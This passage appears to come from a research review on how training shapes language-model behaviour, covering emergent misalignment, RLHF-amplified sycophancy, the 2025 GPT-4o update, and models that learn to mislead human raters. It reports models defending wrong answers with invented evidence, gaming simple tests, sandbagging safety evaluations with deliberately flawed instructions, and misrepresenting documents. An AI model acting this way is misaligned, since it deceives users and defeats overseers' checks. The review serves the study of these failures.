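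In one sense, these results show harmful behavior generalizing very well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They didn't find a strong example. At least in their experiments, the broad change seems to have been easier for the model to learn than the narrow one.

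If bad training can change a model's character this easily, good training should spread too. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 good examples, and OpenAI's training for beneficial traits also carried over to new subjects. But repairs can seem more robust than they are. Rao and colleagues initially found that 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a model and seemed to protect it from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

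### Broad transfer and the intended lesson

Even extensive corrective training can leave a model misaligned in situations the tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for a format resembling code.

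Mixing good and bad data had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary conversation, but 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and those for fish contained poison. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers if the user was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time if the user was bored on a fishing trip. The 20% model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, so a standard truthfulness test would not have revealed the problem.

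These results suggest that a model learns which character to play in each setting, which complicates the idea that training gives it a single good or bad character. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' questions often differed substantially in which behaviors had become worse. One general "evil" trait wouldn't explain those differences.

A behavior can therefore spread widely even if the model hasn't learned what its developers intended. Training on the helpful, harmless and honest conversations changed the model's answers to many questions that weren't in them, but the model had learned to behave well mainly when a prompt didn't resemble the insecure code. The effect of compliance training carried over from English to Chinese, but many helpful-only models also complied when a system prompt told them not to.

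Truthfulness training can go wrong in the same way. The models that learned to reject illogical requests about drugs also failed to fulfill some legitimate ones. A test with only false premises can't show whether a model has learned to check if something is true or just to object.

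## Does training for helpfulness make models less truthful?

Training on human approval could make a model agree too readily, because people often like to hear that they are right. The evidence that this training causes sycophancy is mixed, although many researchers blame it.

### How approval becomes agreement

Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If raters choose a response that agrees over one that corrects the user slightly more than half the time, the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. RLHF can then turn that small difference into a strong tendency to agree.

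Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed this process mathematically. The model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the probability before RLHF, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. In the simplest case, raters choose any agreeing response over any correcting one with probability q. The reward gap is then the log odds of that choice, so

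odds of agreeing after RLHF = odds before × [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β).

For a model that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before RLHF, this gives:

| Raters who prefer agreement | Agreement after RLHF, strong penalty (β = 1) | Agreement after RLHF, weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |

A 55% preference for agreement would be easy to overlook in the data, but with a weak penalty it more than triples how often the model agrees. If raters slightly prefer corrections, the same training makes the model more truthful. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time after training with the same 55% preference and weak penalty.

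Real pairs of responses differ in quality, so the average log odds matter more than which response raters usually prefer. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but prefer an excellent correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log odds for agreement are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average even though raters prefer agreement in most comparisons.

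Raters may prefer agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person holds the belief.

### What raters and reward models prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of these preferences. It starts by showing that five assistants of the time were sycophantic in ordinary tasks. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

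They then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs, and used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

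Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

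The 95% figure partly reflects the extra effort put into the sycophantic responses. The researchers picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail and good writing. The 45% figure is more worrying because those corrections included explanations.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often correct. They graded how strongly responses validated users' claims in three preference datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. This gap of 10.6 points was the largest of the three, and the smallest was 1.5. Gaps were often large where the user was right. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in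 Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally prefer flattery. That seems right, but a small preference can still have a large effect after RLHF. When one response was more agreeable than the other in Anthropic's data, it was preferred 59% of the time. Even if most of that agreement was appropriate, a reward model could learn the simpler rule that agreement is good, and so reward agreeing with users who are wrong.

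Reward models seem to learn this rule in part. Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

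Automated judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play down those values. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that the effect can occur but doesn't show that it is common.

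### Sycophancy before preference training

The researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that training on human ratings could lead models to seek approval in unwanted ways. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models for this behavior by describing a user with certain political or philosophical views and asking the model for its own opinion. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's views more often. RLHF did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it.

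*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trend with size in Google's PaLM. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which is supervised training on tasks phrased as instructions, also raised sycophancy in the 8-billion-parameter model by 26%. That training used no human ratings of responses, so a preference for flattery among raters can't explain the increase.

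Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made the most direct test. They measured three open models after each stage of training. Two of their measures were how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, and how often it agreed with the user's opinion:

| Model | Measure | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
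| SmolLM3 3B | Gives up a correct answer | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Gives up a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Gives up a correct answer | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Agrees with an opinion | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Agrees with an opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Agrees with an opinion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

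Preference training made two of the three models better at keeping a correct answer. Agreement with opinions rose mostly before preference training in two models. In OLMo 3, the largest rise came afterwards, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, even though that stage doesn't reward pleasing anyone.

This is good evidence against preference training as the main cause in these models, but it doesn't rule out some influence from human preferences. Stronger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and they may have passed on their sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred responses also scored higher than the rejected ones along a sycophancy direction that Yang and colleagues had found in the activations. The high rates after pretraining are hard to interpret, because a model that hasn't learned to hold a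 conversation may change its answer out of confusion rather than deference.

### Size and current models

Later work on factual questions finds the opposite trend with model size. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a user's wrong opinion, although wrong opinions lowered the accuracy of every model tested. *SyPS* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least sensitive to social cues, but that sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so size alone explains little of the variation.

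Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from the kinds of questions they asked. Perez's and Wei's groups asked models for opinions on matters with no correct answer, where knowing more gives a model no reason to disagree with the user. A larger model may also be better at working out which option the user would choose. On factual questions, a larger model is more likely to know the answer and be confident in it.

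Current models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones and, on average, agreed with and flattered its users. There has been no significant trend since 2024. These measures capture one-sidedness more than falsehood, so they don't show that the models' factual claims became less accurate.

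Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. The truth of a claim is the same for every user, but that isn't enough to keep a model's answers consistent across users.

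### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

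OpenAI's tests hadn't included one for sycophancy. The new model did well on general evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it. The trial had the same weakness as the training, since both relied on whether people liked the responses.

This fits Shapira and colleagues' account, including their conjecture about people who rate responses to their own prompts. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal may not have been the main cause. A biased minority of users might also be enough to make a model less honest. In a separate experiment on interactions between people and an assistant, Hu and colleagues found that the assistant became more dishonest when only 10% of users were biased.

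### More convincing, but not more correct

Preference training could also make a model less truthful when the user has expressed no opinion. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, while the share of immoral acts the models failed to identify improved from 56.8% to about 39%.

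The models had only 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, on which early models of this size did little better than guessing. If the 25% drop is relative, as it seems to be, it could mean a fall from 28% to 21%. Picking a wrong option is also different from telling a user something false. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, before the models learned from any comparisons.

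The gain in ethics may also be misleading. Every act in that test was wrong, so the right answer was always "Yes, this is against human morality." In another test, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with offensive stereotypes, and the share answering "Yes" rose from under 40% to over 80%. A general tendency to say yes would explain both changes, and the researchers suggest that sycophancy caused the second.

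InstructGPT, by contrast, was usually modestly more truthful than GPT-3, although Ouyang and colleagues also prioritized helpfulness in training. The two projects used different data, models and forms of TruthfulQA, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Still, training on preferences about helpfulness doesn't always make a model less truthful.

A more serious worry is that people may not notice when it does. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the output was correct, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program. For questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on judgments of similar answers. These were the changes after RLHF, in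 percentage points:

| Task and reward | Outputs people judged correct | Wrong outputs people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 | +18.3 |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tended to run.

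People with more time would probably have caught more of these errors. Wen and colleagues also trained the programming model on a stand-in for human ratings, rewarding it when a program passed its two simplest tests. But real raters are often short of time too, and the experiment shows what can happen when they can't reliably check the answer.

The models may not have known they were misleading anyone. A probe that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here. Perhaps the probe measured the wrong thing, or perhaps the model didn't represent its bad arguments as false. In the second case, RLHF would have made the model less truthful without making it less honest, and even a perfect honesty probe would find nothing.

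### When harmlessness conflicts with truth

Training for harmlessness can also reward falsehoods. For example, a model might avoid explaining how to pick a lock by falsely claiming not to know. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment*, used interpretability tools to detect such lies in harmless responses, and found that making models more honest could make them more harmful. They then changed the preference training to constrain the models' internal representations, and report that the resulting models were more honest, helpful and harmless. The conflict may therefore come partly from the training method rather than the aims themselves.

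Newer models sometimes lie more elaborately. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but contain deliberate errors.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a less obvious conflict, in which a user asks for a summary of a document that makes a false or offensive claim. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were the same except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made the opposite claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement. The researchers then subtracted the share of faithful summaries of the unwelcome claims from the share for the welcome ones. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

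| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The errors also became harder to notice. On safety topics, the larger Tülu model reported the opposite of the document's claim, with no sign of the change, in 6.2% of summaries after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% after preference training. Larger models generally had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 32.3.

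These models override what the user asked for, so they aren't being sycophantic. Suppose a document claims that a safe vaccine causes paralysis, and the model summarizes it as saying the vaccine is safe. The model seems to have learned to avoid repeating false or harmful claims, which usually looks like truthfulness but here makes it misrepresent the document.

Safety training explains only part of this. When Zahraei and colleagues retrained a model without the safety data, its summaries on safety topics became more faithful, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The gap fell further, from 21.6 to 10.7, when they rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was always preferred. Telling models to be faithful helped most of the fifteen but made five worse. One of those five had often reported the claim with a disclaimer, which the new instruction forbade.

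### Training against sycophancy

Wei and colleagues tried to teach models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion of it. They turned labeled examples from 17 language datasets into true or false claims, such as "'This movie is great' is positive sentiment." They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and trained the models to give the correct answer either way.

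In one of their tests, all but the smallest instruction-tuned models rejected absurd sums like "1 + 1 = 956446" almost every time when the user gave no opinion. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. After the new training, the larger models rejected the sums almost perfectly even when the user endorsed them, although the added data included no math. The models also repeated users' opinions on politics and philosophy 4.7% to 10% less often, even though the added data covered only claims with correct answers.

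The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead learned to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it often couldn't tell whether the training claims were true. They had tried to remove claims that each model got wrong, but a model that guesses will get some right by chance. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically. If a model can't tell which claims are true, the correct answers are effectively random for it, and it can't learn that they don't depend on the user's opinion.

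This is encouraging evidence that truthfulness can carry over to new subjects, but the tests pressured the model in much the same way as training did. In training and in both tests, a user introduced themselves, gave an opinion and asked the model to choose an option. Neither test had a user dispute a correct answer, as Sharma's and Yang's groups did. Every sum in the arithmetic test was false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored perfectly, though training on both true and false claims makes it less likely that the model did this.

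### Too little truthfulness or too much helpfulness?

Sycophancy could mean that truthfulness fails to generalize to users who hold mistaken opinions. It could also mean that helpfulness generalizes too broadly, so that a model trained to follow users' instructions also agrees with their opinions.

The results with PaLM favor the second explanation. The models could identify the incorrect sums, so they didn't lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Instruction tuning mostly used tasks with correct answers, so it rewarded accuracy as well as compliance, but it still made the models more likely to repeat a user's views. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training data never distinguished opinions from instructions. After they added examples that made this distinction, accuracy carried over to arithmetic.

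But helpfulness training can't be the whole cause, because the models that Yang and colleagues studied often gave up correct answers before they had been trained to be helpful. Models also don't always do what users want. Many defer to a mistaken professor but, when asked to summarize a false document, override the request and don't accurately report what it says. This suggests that they have learned separate habits for different conflicts rather than a general ranking of truth and helpfulness.

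Where helpfulness generalizes too well, it is only helpfulness in the narrow sense of pleasing the user, since a sycophantic answer doesn't give a mistaken user what they need.
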